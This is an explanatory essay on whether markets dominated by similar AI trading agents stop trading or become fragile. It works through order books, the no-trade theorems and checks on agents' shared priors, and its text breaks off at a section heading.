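# Do markets dominated by similar AI agents stop trading or become fragile?

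## What has to be judged: trading volume, liquidity and similar agents

An AI trading agent is a program that uses a learned model to choose and place orders in a market with little or no human approval. Many of the newest agents run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that companies use to build many products. A handful of firms supply these models, so thousands of agents with different owners may interpret news and weigh risks in much the same way.

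Economic theory and market history point to different problems in a market dominated by similar agents. Under the no-trade theorems, rational traders who start from the same beliefs will not trade with one another solely because they have private information. A market of like-minded agents might therefore trade little or not at all. History suggests that such a market might be fragile, meaning that a modest shock tends to cause a large price move or a loss of liquidity. Traders who followed the same rules have sold at the same moment and driven prices down together. Either problem can occur without the other, so a supervisor who treats them as one will monitor the wrong measures.

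### How orders make a price

An exchange collects orders and matches them. A limit order names a price, such as "buy 400 shares at $20.00 or less", and waits until someone accepts it. A market order names no price and takes the best one on offer. The list of waiting limit orders is the order book. Here is a small one for an invented share:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
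| $20.10 | | 1,000 |
| $20.05 | | 700 |
| $20.02 | | 300 |
| $20.00 | 400 | |
| $19.99 | 600 | |
| $19.95 | 500 | |
| $19.80 | 1,000 | |

If the highest bid for a share is $20.00 and the lowest asking price is $20.02, the spread is two cents. Depth is the number of shares traders have offered to buy or sell near those prices.

Now someone sends a market order to sell 2,000 shares. The first 400 sell at $20.00, the next 600 at $19.99, then 500 at $19.95, and the last 500 at $19.80. The seller gets an average of about $19.93 a share. The best remaining buyer now pays $19.80, so the spread has widened from 2 cents to 22. The midpoint between the best prices has dropped from $20.01 to $19.91, or about 50 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), although nothing about the company has changed. Similarity matters because ten agents that each sell 200 shares in the same second have the same effect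 as one seller of 2,000.

That drop is the order's price impact. It usually fades as new buyers post orders, so the same 2,000 shares sold in small pieces over a day might hardly move the price. For larger orders, researchers often use a square-root rule. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, builds a simulation of AI-managed portfolios on a version of it:

d = Y × σ × √F

Here d is the price move, σ is the share's current volatility (the typical size of its daily moves), F is the buying or selling that the market has not yet absorbed, as a fraction of a normal day's volume, and Y is a constant. If Y is 1 and a share typically moves 2 per cent a day, unabsorbed selling equal to 1 per cent of daily volume pushes the price down 0.2 per cent, and four times as much selling pushes it down 0.4 per cent. Sellers therefore get the worst prices when many people want to sell. If volatility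 doubles, so does the impact of each order.

Much of the depth in a real order book comes from market makers, who offer to buy and to sell at all times and earn the spread. In the example, a market maker buys at $20.00, sells at $20.02 and keeps two cents. But if it buys at $20.00 from a seller who knows of bad news, and the share then falls to $19.50, it loses as much as it earns on twenty-five ordinary round trips. Market makers can afford such losses because many of their customers are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to information about the asset's value, such as a family selling shares to pay for a house or a pension fund investing this month's contributions. When market makers suspect that the other side is better informed, or when prices jump around, they widen the spread or cancel their orders.

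### Quiet markets and thin markets

Volume is the amount traded. Liquidity is how much someone could buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always, so volume is an imperfect measure of liquidity.

If the ten agents all hold the share, read the same announcement and conclude that it is now worth $21, none of them will sell at $20.02. The owners of the existing sell orders cancel them and post new ones near $21, and buyers raise their bids to match. The price is now accurate, even though no shares have traded. Whether the market is also liquid depends on how many shares buyers are bidding for below $21 and how many sellers are offering above it.

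In a panic, trading volume rises while liquidity falls. Holders sell at any price and fast traders buy and resell within seconds, all of which adds to the day's volume, but the market makers have withdrawn. Without the buy orders at $19.99 and $19.95 in the small book above, a sale of only 500 shares would reach $19.80. Something like this happened in US share markets on 6 May 2010, when trading was extremely heavy and the buy orders near the last price almost disappeared for some minutes.

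Trading volume and fragility need separate measurements. Measuring volume means counting trades and checking whether anyone who needed to trade was unable to. A fall in volume does little harm if the missing trades were bets between people with equally good information, and more harm if a pension fund can no longer find a buyer. Measuring fragility means tracking, on bad days, the spread, the depth, and the cost of selling a fixed amount, because averages over calm months reveal little about what happens when buyers leave together.

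### Four ways for agents to be alike

Agents can be "the same" in at least four ways. They may run on the same model, read the same data, hold the same prior beliefs, or follow the same automatic rules for cutting risk. People often infer one of these from another, but any of these inferences can be wrong.

Agents built on the same model can trade differently. Two customers of one broker can pick the same model, but one may ask it for steady dividends while the other asks for short-term bets on options and adds a paid data feed. Even agents with the same model, instructions and data may place different orders. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents built on language models, note that such agents do not reliably repeat a decision when given identical inputs, and that they carry memories between sessions that shape later orders.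 Agents built on different models can also behave alike. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave one fake headline to three models from three companies, and all three sold their whole position.

Traders who use the same data can make opposite trades as easily as identical ones. When a price falls, a trend-follower has reason to sell and a bargain hunter to buy.

Prior beliefs are the probabilities a trader holds before receiving any private information, and traders who hold the same ones have a common prior. Suppose two agents both initially put the chance that a retailer will beat its sales forecast at 60 per cent. One then buys satellite pictures of the retailer's car parks and finds them empty. The two now disagree because they have different data, even though they started with the same prior. Two agents on the same model could also start with different priors,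 because they have different instructions from their owners and different stored memories. The no-trade theorems depend on a common prior, which is the hardest of the four kinds of similarity to observe from outside.

Automatic risk rules do not depend on an agent's opinion of any company. A common one is the volatility target. The agent chooses a level of risk, say 12 per cent a year, and reduces its risky holdings whenever measured volatility rises above that level. If volatility reaches 24 per cent, it holds half as much. Two agents that use this rule with the same numbers will then both sell half on the same day, even if they disagree about every share in the market.

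The distinction can change what a supervisor should worry about. In Kohli's simulation, the automatic rules deepened the worst market-wide sell-offs. Heavier reliance on one model provider did not, though it crowded agents into the same individual shares. This is partly because Kohli's model lets shared opinions tilt a client's portfolio only slightly away from a fixed mix, so they have little power to cause a mass exit from shares. Wang and Saxena's agents sold everything in response to a headline, and a market of such agents could crash because of shared opinions alone. Which result applies to a real market depends on how much freedom owners give their agents, which can be checked.

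### Three kinds of trading program

Computers have traded for decades. Older trading algorithms follow rules that a person wrote, such as selling if the price falls 5 per cent or buying a tenth of the order every half hour. Anyone with the code can predict what the program will do.

A reinforcement learner is given a goal instead of rules. It tries actions, receives a reward such as profit, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Its strategy can surprise the people who built it. If several learners share a market, each adapts to the others.

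A language-model agent is built on a model trained on enormous amounts of text, and can take instructions in plain English and read news as well as prices. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, distinguishes agents from models that only forecast prices. An agent uses its observations and memory to place an order or change its holdings, and the result feeds into its next decision. Only 80 of the studies both had a system produce tradable actions and tested those actions in a backtest, a simulation or a live market.

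Ren and colleagues write that supervisors of older algorithms could assume that someone had written the logic down, that the firm's own books recorded the program's state, and that an approved version would behave the same way until somebody changed it. They say none of these assumptions holds for language-model agents. The company that hosts the model can also update it without any action by the trading firm, and one update may change the behaviour of many firms' agents overnight.

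Real products mix types of agent. Developers now use reinforcement learning to tune language models on trading profits, and a language-model agent may run on top of a traditional volatility target. A checker should find out which part of the system sends the sell order.

### How much AI trading there is in late 2026

The clearest figures come from one American retail broker. Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own AI agents in May. On 29 September it announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, which are separate accounts that hold the only money an agent can use. The company also said that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described this as agents "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, which is a much larger claim because an agent can use a tool to look up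 a price without trading.

The 150,000 figure is about half of one per cent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers. 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's October earnings call, gives more than $250 million in agentic accounts and nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, so agentic accounts held about six cents of every hundred dollars. Management said that use was accelerating. Some of these accounts may not use AI trading agents in the strict sense, because the agents that Robinhood has now built into its app require the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off.

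These built-in agents can also end up similar without anyone planning it. In the demonstration that Roberts saw, customers chose among three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and the cheapest OpenAI model is free until the end of the year. All the agents get the same market data sources unless the customer pays for more. Elsewhere, eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents.

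Kohli cites two measures of how concentrated the supply of models is. In September 2026 one provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use, and a 2025 estimate gave three providers 88 per cent of business spending on models. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares, is 1 for a monopoly and 0.25 for four equal firms. It is 0.66 for chatbot use, equivalent to one and a half equal-sized providers, and about 0.28 for business spending, equivalent to three and a half. Neither figure covers trading agents specifically. The business figure is probably the better guide, since brokers and fund managers buy models the way other firms do, but a supervisor would have to ask brokers which models they use to confirm this.

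Far more people take advice from AI than let it trade. In a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors by Investing.com, which Kohli also cites, 62 per cent had used AI tools for investment decisions, and 22 per cent had used them to help with portfolio decisions. Advice can still make people trade alike if a million of them ask the same chatbot whether to sell and get the same answer, though they will act on it at different speeds and some will ignore it.

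Professionals seem cautious about AI agents. Nearly half of the firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, regularly use generative AI, but its autonomy is limited. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders pointed to the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders may be biased because their jobs are at stake, but the small sums at Robinhood are consistent with their view for now.

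On these numbers, language-model agents do not dominate any large share market. They could matter much sooner in a thinly traded share, where a few hundred agents might place most of a morning's orders, or in a new marketplace built for agents.

### The order of the checks

The first thing to judge in any such market is volume, which depends on whether traders who think alike have anything to bet on, whether the actual agents meet the conditions of the no-trade theorems, and what other reasons to trade remain, such as a need for cash or a wish to reduce risk. The next is how similarly the agents act, regardless of what their owners say about the underlying models, and how the market compares with earlier cases in which similar algorithms traded together. It is then possible to calculate how far automatic selling would trigger more selling, and to test how the agents react to the same false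 news. Agents that learn must also be checked for whether they have come to hold back from competing or to trade in step. Safeguards are judged last because the right ones depend on the problem, and a trading pause that stops a selling spiral does not help a market in which nobody wants to trade.

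## Ask whether traders who think alike have anything to bet on

In a speculative trade, each side expects to profit because it thinks the other has the value wrong. The two sides will trade only if they still disagree after one of them makes an offer. When Ben offers to sell Anna an asset, she learns something about his opinion from the offer. If they started with the same beliefs and both reason well, she learns enough to see that she has nothing to gain.

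### Two signals and a price of 50

Suppose an asset will pay either 100 or 0, with equal chance. Anna and Ben each receive a private signal, good or bad. Each signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and errors in the two signals are independent. Anna's signal is good and Ben's is bad.

*Bayesian Games and No Trade*, a university lecture, sets out the easiest way to update, which is with odds. The odds that the asset pays 100 start at 1 to 1. A good signal is four times as likely if the asset will pay 100 (80 per cent against 20), so it multiplies the odds by four. Anna's odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent, so she values the asset at 80. A bad signal divides the odds by four, so Ben values it at 20.

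At a price of 50, each seems to gain 30 from a sale. But Anna can infer Ben's signal from his willingness to sell at 50. With a good signal he would value the asset at 80 and keep it, so his signal must be bad. She multiplies the odds by four for her signal and divides by four for his, which brings them back to 1 to 1, so the asset is worth 50 to her. Ben reasons the same way and also arrives at 50. Neither expects to gain, and if either dislikes risk even slightly, they won't trade.

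Haggling does not help. At 60, Anna would be paying 60 for something she would value at 50 as soon as Ben said yes. At 40, Ben would be giving away 10. The other combinations of signals offer no bet either:

| Anna's signal | Ben's signal | How often | Anna's value alone | Ben's value alone | Value given both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 34% | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| good | bad | 16% | 80 | 20 | 50 |
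| bad | good | 16% | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| bad | bad | 34% | 20 | 20 | 6 |

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a general result about such disagreements. He starts from a set of states, each a full description of the world, including what each person has learned. Exactly one state is true. Each person has an information partition, which sorts the states into groups called cells. A person learns which cell the true state is in but cannot tell the states within that cell apart. In the table, Anna can tell the top two rows from the bottom two but cannot tell the first row from the second.

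Both people have the same prior over the states. A person's posterior for an event is the probability they give it after learning their cell. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The theorem is that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal.

The proof checks for common knowledge by building a set of states, P. P starts with the true state and every state that Anna cannot rule out. We then add every state that Ben could not rule out if any state already in P were the true one, do the same for Anna, and keep alternating until there are no new states to add. Something is common knowledge if it holds in every state in P.

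P consists of whole cells of Anna's partition. If her posterior for event A is common knowledge, it must be the same number, q₁, in every one of those cells. So for each cell C,

p(A and C) = q₁ × p(C)

Adding up over her cells in P gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P). P is also made up of whole cells of Ben's partition, so the same sum with his posterior gives p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P). Therefore q₁ = q₂. Similarly, if every class in a school is 60 per cent girls, the whole school is 60 per cent girls. If the same pupils are grouped by bus route instead, and every route has the same share of girls, that share must also be 60 per cent.

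Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann gave a case with four equally likely states, here numbered 1 to 4, and asked for the probability that the true state is 1 or 4. Anna learns only whether the state is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4. Ben learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Anna's answer is one half and Ben's is one third, and each knows the other's answer. Their answers can still differ because Ben cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Anna would not know whether his answer was one third or one.

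Anna and Ben come to agree once they tell each other their estimates. Ben announces "one third", so everyone rules out state 4. If the state were 3, Anna would now drop to zero, but she repeats "one half", so Ben rules out state 3 and moves to one half too.

This can take several rounds, because people can reach the same figure from different amounts of evidence. Suppose two people each toss the same coin of unknown bias, and both begin by treating every bias as equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is two thirds after one head in one toss, and also after three heads in four tosses. Someone who hears only "two thirds" cannot tell which of these records produced it, and may reasonably give more weight to her own tosses. Aumann concluded that if the two keep exchanging revised figures, the figures will eventually match.

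The common prior is the assumption people most often dispute. John Harsanyi, another game theorist, defended it by arguing that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, pointing out that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly, though perhaps only because each suspects the other of systematic errors.

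### The no-trade theorem and its conditions

Aumann's theorem is about opinions. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea to markets with any number of traders and goods. They separated the events that affect traders directly, such as a failed harvest, from signals about those events, such as a private crop report. Their no-trade theorem has four conditions:

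1. The traders are risk-averse, so none of them prefers a gamble to a sure sum equal to its average payout.
2. They interpret signals the same way. They may disagree about how likely a failed harvest is, but they agree on how likely a gloomy report would be if the harvest were going to fail, and how likely if it were not.
3. The starting allocation leaves no mutual gains. Before the signals arrive, no deal that depends on the harvest could make one trader better off without making another worse off. An earlier round of trading in a complete set of markets would bring this about.
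4. At the moment of trading, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible, so that what some give up covers what others receive, and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading.

Under these conditions, no trader can gain from a trade prompted by private information. If the traders are strictly risk-averse, meaning that they always prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, they do not trade at all. The result holds whether they trade in an auction, on an exchange or in a phone call between two dealers.

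Traders with a common prior always meet the second condition, but traders with different priors can meet it too. *Bayesian Games and No Trade* gives the example of two people who disagree about how likely one of them is to lose his job. One puts the chance at 10 per cent and the other at 5, but both think that a worker who is about to be fired has an even chance of getting a warning at his review. If they also agree on how often a safe worker gets a warning, they interpret the review in the same way. They can bet on the firing itself, but the third condition assumes that they have already done so, so the review gives them no new reason to bet.

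The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that after the signals arrive it is common knowledge that some trade suits everybody, and that Anna strictly gains from it. Let P be the set of states that the check for common knowledge produces. Before the signals arrived, the traders could have signed a contract to carry out that trade if the true state lies in P, and otherwise do nothing. In each of their cells within P, the traders expect to do at least as well with the trade as without it, so this also holds on average over those cells, as in Aumann's proof. Outside P the contract changes nothing. So the contract would have made Anna better off and nobody worse off before any signals arrived.

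That would contradict the third condition, except that the contract depends on the signals and the condition covers only deals that depend on the harvest alone. Milgrom and Stokey therefore replace what each trader receives under each harvest outcome with its average over the signals. These averages still balance across traders, because the traders agree on how likely each signal is given the harvest. The averaging makes no trader worse off, because none of them likes risk. The resulting deal depends only on the harvest, helps Anna and hurts no one, which the third condition rules out.

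The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's line about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

### How far the traders have to reason

The fourth condition asks a lot of the traders. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate it with a one-dollar bet and a signal that takes one of five values. Anna learns the exact value only if it is 5, and Ben only if it is 1. Otherwise each can narrow it down to two values:

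| Signal | How often | Anna's chance of winning | What Anna knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the signal is 3. Anna knows that it is 3 or 4 and gives herself a two-thirds chance of winning. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3 and also gives himself two thirds. Naive traders would bet, and so would traders who reason one step further. Anna can work out that Ben would accept whether the signal was 3 or 4, since at 4 he would put his chance at five ninths. She therefore learns nothing from his acceptance and still bets.

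Now suppose Anna and Ben discuss the bet first. Anna would refuse at signal 5 and Ben at signal 1, so if both say yes, they can rule out those two signals. If the signal were 2, Anna would now know it, see that her chance of winning was only one in four, and back out. At signal 4, Ben would back out for the same reason. If both say yes again, the signal must be 3, where the odds are even and a slightly risk-averse trader would decline. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) showed that simply discussing whether a bet is acceptable will make it unacceptable, provided that the two parties share a prior and it is common knowledge what each can observe.

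How much traders reason therefore affects how much they trade. Two traders with the same prior and the same signals would bet if they stopped reasoning after one step, but not if they continued.

### Prices can move without any trade

If nobody trades, private information might seem to stay private. Milgrom and Stokey's second theorem is that it need not. When the market reopens after the signals have arrived, there is an equilibrium in which prices reflect everyone's signals combined and all the traders are content to keep what they hold. The new prices follow a simple rule:

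new price of a claim on an outcome = old price × probability of all the signals together, given that outcome

A claim is a contract that pays one unit if a given outcome occurs, and only the ratios between prices matter. In the market with two signals, a claim on the asset paying 100 and a claim on its paying 0 start at the same price. The probability that both signals are good is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the asset will pay 100, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if it will pay 0. When both are good, the first claim therefore becomes sixteen times as expensive as the second, and the asset's price rises from 50 to 94 without any trades. If the signals conflict, both probabilities are 0.16, so the price stays at 50.

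A third theorem covers equilibria in which traders can infer only part of the private information from prices. Even then, once a trader has seen how prices changed, her own signal no longer affects her beliefs.

So prices can be accurate even when nobody trades, as when the ten agents all repriced a share at $21. A large price move without trades is not in itself a sign of fragility, since the move from 50 to 94 matches the change in the asset's value.

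Milgrom and Stokey ended by asking why anyone would gather information they cannot profit from, and how information gets into prices if the people who have it do not trade. They thought that only a model of how prices form could answer these questions. Glasner (2021), in *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument*, objects that their assumption of rational expectations removes the need for such a model. Under that assumption, traders draw correct inferences from everything they observe, so every trader can already calculate the right price. He adds that a price change can have several causes, so traders cannot safely infer from the change alone what news caused it.

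The objection is more serious for the theorems about prices than for the no-trade theorem, which holds even if traders see no prices. Theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that like-minded traders will stop trading than to the claim that their prices will be accurate. A supervisor who finds that trading has stopped should check whether quotes move when news arrives, because the last price may be out of date.

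### Why the chance to resell does not help

A trader might agree that an asset is worth 50 and still pay 60, hoping to sell it for 70 tomorrow. In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) asked whether that hope could sustain speculation among rational traders with a common prior.

Tirole began with a single round of trading in which nobody has a risk to insure. One trader's gain is another's loss, and no one takes part without expecting at least to break even, so everyone must expect exactly to break even. He compared this to a seminar speaker who offers to bet that a proposition is true. Only a listener with a counterexample would accept, so the speaker should not offer the bet.

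If traders can resell an asset in later rounds but the market has a known last day, no one will pay more on that day than the final dividend is worth. Buyers on the day before can work this out, and so can buyers on each earlier day, so there is never a price bubble, meaning a price above the value of the remaining dividends.

If trading has no last day, buying into a bubble can look reasonable at every step. In Tirole's example, an asset pays 1 each period, and traders value money next period at half of money now. The dividends are therefore worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, but the price could still be 2, then 3, 5, 9 and so on. A buyer who pays 2 receives a dividend of 1 next period and resells the asset for 3. That total of 4 is worth 2 now, so the buyer breaks even. Two traders could pass the asset back and forth this way forever.

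The plans fail when the traders look further ahead than the next sale. The first owner can secure 2 by selling once and leaving the market. The other trader can secure 0 by buying once, reselling and leaving. Together these plans are worth 2, but the asset pays dividends worth only 1, so they cannot both succeed. With any finite number of traders, someone ends up holding the overpriced asset. Tirole proved that if they all plan over the whole future, there is no bubble and the price equals the value of the dividends.

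A bubble can last if new buyers keep arriving forever, because each generation sells to the next. Tirole remarked that stamps, paintings and diamonds seem to sell for more than their fundamental value. Speculation also returns when traders have different priors. Levin (2006), in *Knowledge and Equilibrium*, works through an example from Harrison and Kreps in which one group of investors thinks each dividend is a coin toss and another thinks dividends never change. After a period with no dividend, neither group thinks the asset's future dividends are worth more than 1.50, but it sells for 2.40 because the buyers plan to sell to the other group as soon as a dividend arrives.

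### When the data are the same too

Traders who share both a prior and their data already agree, so they have nothing to bet on. If Anna and Ben had both seen the same good signal, each would value the asset at 80 and neither would sell for less. The no-trade theorem matters when traders' data differ, because it can rule out speculative trade even where private valuations of 80 and 20 would lead most people to expect it. The designer of an agent marketplace therefore could not restore speculative trade just by giving the agents different data feeds, if the agents met the theorem's other conditions.

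Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion because they use "trade" to mean a failure to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In their model, two players who know everything about a game each commit to a repeating sequence of moves, and more computing power means a longer sequence. AI agents with identical computing power may trade in this sense, while agents with slightly different power need not.

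In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. When each player repeats a fixed sequence of moves and the sequences are the same length, they stay aligned. One player can always do better by lining up her moves against the other's, and he can then do better by changing his. If one sequence is a single step longer, every move in it meets every move in the other equally often, which leaves almost nothing to exploit. The result is sound, but it gives no reason to expect identical agents to buy and sell shares, because no asset changes hands in the game and neither player has private information.

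*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) offers more direct evidence from simulated markets with AI traders. The agents traded more when their beliefs about future prices were further apart, which fits the idea that speculation needs disagreement. They also did not meet all the conditions of the theorem, since rational traders with a common prior could not have kept trading on their differences.

### Trades the theorem does not rule out

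The no-trade theorem covers only trade caused by differences in information. Its third condition fails as soon as somebody's circumstances change. A family that needs cash for a house can sell shares to a saver, and both gain even if they agree exactly on what the shares are worth. The same is true of a farmer who sells a crop in advance to avoid a risk. A new marketplace of like-minded agents might therefore be busy at first, while the agents trade to reach holdings that suit them, and then go quiet until their owners' needs change.

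Levin finds the theorem nearly impossible to reconcile with the enormous volume of trade in real financial markets, which suggests that real traders break at least one of its conditions. One condition is that traders share a common prior, and *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) proves that without one there is always some bet they would all accept. But *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) gives a condition on how far traders can verify an asset's value that rules out such bets whatever their priors.

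A little trading for other reasons can also support a lot of trading on information. In *No-Trade Theorems*, Rasmusen (2004) imagines a share that is equally likely to be worth 200 or 300. Its owner, Alice, knows which, but Bob, the only buyer, does not. If information is her only possible motive, she cannot profit from selling to him. Rasmusen then adds a 10 per cent chance that Alice has quarrelled with the company's president, which makes the share worth 95 less to her than to anyone else. Bob will now pay up to about 209, because she might be selling a good share out of spite. At that price, a sale happens 55 per cent of the time. In about four fifths of those sales, Alice has not quarrelled with the president and sells only because she knows the share is worth 200.

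## Check whether AI agents meet the theorems' conditions

The no-trade theorem is a poor guide to a real market unless the traders come close to meeting its conditions. Agents that run on one model share their training and their way of reasoning, but this doesn't guarantee that they meet every condition, so each one needs its own check. Risk aversion depends mainly on what owners tell their agents to do, and mutual gains from trade depend on the owners' circumstances. The remaining conditions concern the agents' starting beliefs, what they know about one another and how well they reason.

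### Same weights, different beliefs

A model's weights are the numbers, learned during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Agents with the same weights can still get different beliefs from their prompts.

A checker should look first for prompts that change how an agent interprets news. Suppose one owner tells an agent that a company's sales forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, and another owner tells a second agent that they are right 60 per cent of the time. An asset will pay 100 or 0, and both agents start from even odds. A favourable forecast multiplies the first agent's odds by 4 and the second's by 1.5, so they value the asset at 80 and 60. They can trade at 70 even if each knows the other's prompt, as long as each treats its own owner's figure as correct. The next forecast will give them something new to bet on, whereas a difference in starting odds alone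 would support only one bet, as with the two people who disagreed about the risk of losing a job.

Traders with different prior beliefs do not necessarily engage in speculative trade. In *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, Morris (1994) gives necessary and sufficient conditions on prior beliefs for no trade. These conditions depend on the trading environment and on whether the existing allocation is efficient before signals arrive, after each trader has seen only a private signal, or after everyone has seen all the signals.

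Private information can even discourage a bet between people who disagree. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris shows that when two people have different priors and each has private information, each will bet for or against an event at good enough odds, but will accept neither bet at some odds in between. The result requires signals that vary smoothly, and fails if there are only a few possible signals. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that when such traders do trade, the direction follows their disagreement rather than their private information. Heavy speculative trading between copies of a model would suggest that their owners have given them different assumptions, not that some have better data.

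Memory is harder to classify. An agent that has stored last year's sales figures has extra data, which the theorem already allows for. An agent that has stored the conclusion "this sector is overpriced" without the evidence may treat it as a starting belief. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the agent's weights. An agent fine-tuned on ten years of rising prices may expect more rises without being able to list the examples that led it to do so.

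Random sampling also produces different answers. A language model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so two identical agents with identical inputs might put the chance of an interest-rate cut at 55 and 65 per cent. Each figure is the model's average answer plus a random error, so the gap doesn't reflect different priors. An agent that took the error into account would move towards the other's figure until they had nothing to bet on, but an agent that ignores the error will trade on it. To distinguish sampling error from different priors, a checker can ask each agent the same question fifty times before it receives any private data. A lasting gap between the two averages points to different priors, while scatter around the same average points to sampling.

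*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) describes an argument close to Harsanyi's defence of the common prior. It holds that two people with different priors had the same prior before something, perhaps a different teacher, made them differ. Taken to its limit, the argument traces the differences back to DNA. Copies of a model do have a common starting point, the weights that the developer released. Everything since then could count as different experience, in which case the copies would have a common prior. But this works only if an agent treats its prompt as evidence. An obedient agent told to "assume that rates will rise" will act on that assumption, even though the instruction is weak evidence about rates.

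### Whether an agent can know that it faces a copy

The theorem also requires common knowledge that both sides find the trade acceptable, and the usual argument also assumes common knowledge that both are rational. No real trader has such common knowledge. In 1989 Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition, common p-belief. A claim is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. They proved that if two people share a prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is ten percentage points when p is 0.95.

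Close opinions do not rule out trade, however. In the earlier example, Anna had a good signal and Ben a bad one, which made the asset worth 50. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that Ben is a careless agent, who sells on any signal. If he is careful, he sells only on a bad one. Given Anna's good signal, Ben's is bad 32 per cent of the time. Another 6.8 per cent of the time, his signal is good and he sells anyway, and the asset is worth 94. An asset that Ben offers is therefore worth about 58 to Anna on average. A careful Ben with a bad signal can infer Anna's good signal from her interest, so he values the asset at 50. Both will accept a price of 54, and their expected gains come from the careless agent's losses. Traders who do not mind risk could bet any amount on this small gap between their valuations.

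How high p can be depends on what agents can find out about each other. Orders on an ordinary exchange are anonymous, so an agent cannot tell whether it is trading with a copy of itself, a different model or a pension fund. Even if it knew the other agent's model, it would not know that agent's prompt or memory. An agent marketplace could disclose all three, but it would have to do so publicly, because an agent that received the information privately would not know what the others had received.

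An agent that knew it faced an exact copy of itself could ask itself many times what it would offer given each possible signal, and count how often it made the offer it now sees. This would help it interpret the offer, but would not show that the copy reasons well, because the copy would make careless offers as often as the agent does.

### How much talk agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two people with a common prior who keep exchanging estimates, as Anna and Ben did, agree after a finite number of steps. Progress may be invisible for most of that time. For any number n, the paper shows how to construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and then agree.

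They may also agree without having shared what they know. Suppose Anna and Ben each see a different fair coin after it is tossed, and each estimates the probability that the two coins match. Both say one half, so they agree, although together they know the answer. Such cases are rare. For example, if each coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, Anna will say 60 per cent when she sees heads and 40 per cent when she sees tails, which tells Ben what she saw.

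Aaronson asked how long the conversation could last. He counted two people as agreeing if their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of messages they need is at most

1 / (δ × ε²)

The agents need at most 1,000 messages to come within ten percentage points of each other with 90 per cent probability, and at most 64 to come within 25 points with 75 per cent probability. These limits don't depend on how much each agent knows.

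The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over the possible states. Each message lets the listener tell more states apart, which spreads out the listener's estimates and raises this average. As long as the two disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δ × ε². The average cannot exceed 1, so disagreement this large has to end.

In another version with very simple messages, each person says only whether their estimate is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imaginary onlooker who has heard every message but has no private information. This resembles a market in which traders buy, sell or hold at the current price. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δ × ε²), but it is about three million for the ten-point target because Aaronson did not try to make the constant small.

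Other settings are less favourable. An order shows what a trader wants to do but not the trader's estimate. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who announce only the action they think best may need arbitrarily long conversations, even in simple games. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit for many agents and many questions, with one term that grows as the seventh power of the number of agents. Aaronson also assumes that agents are honest, whereas traders can profit by hiding what they know. His method for agents with limited computing power takes far too long to be practical.

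One of his intermediate results would make a good test of trading agents. Suppose Bob puts the chance of an event at 5 per cent and Alice then says 90 per cent. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, though it may be 85 or 95 depending on what else he knows. A tester could run many such exchanges between two agents. If the listener usually moves to about halfway between the two estimates, the agents do not share a prior or do not update correctly.

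### People trade when theory predicts no trade

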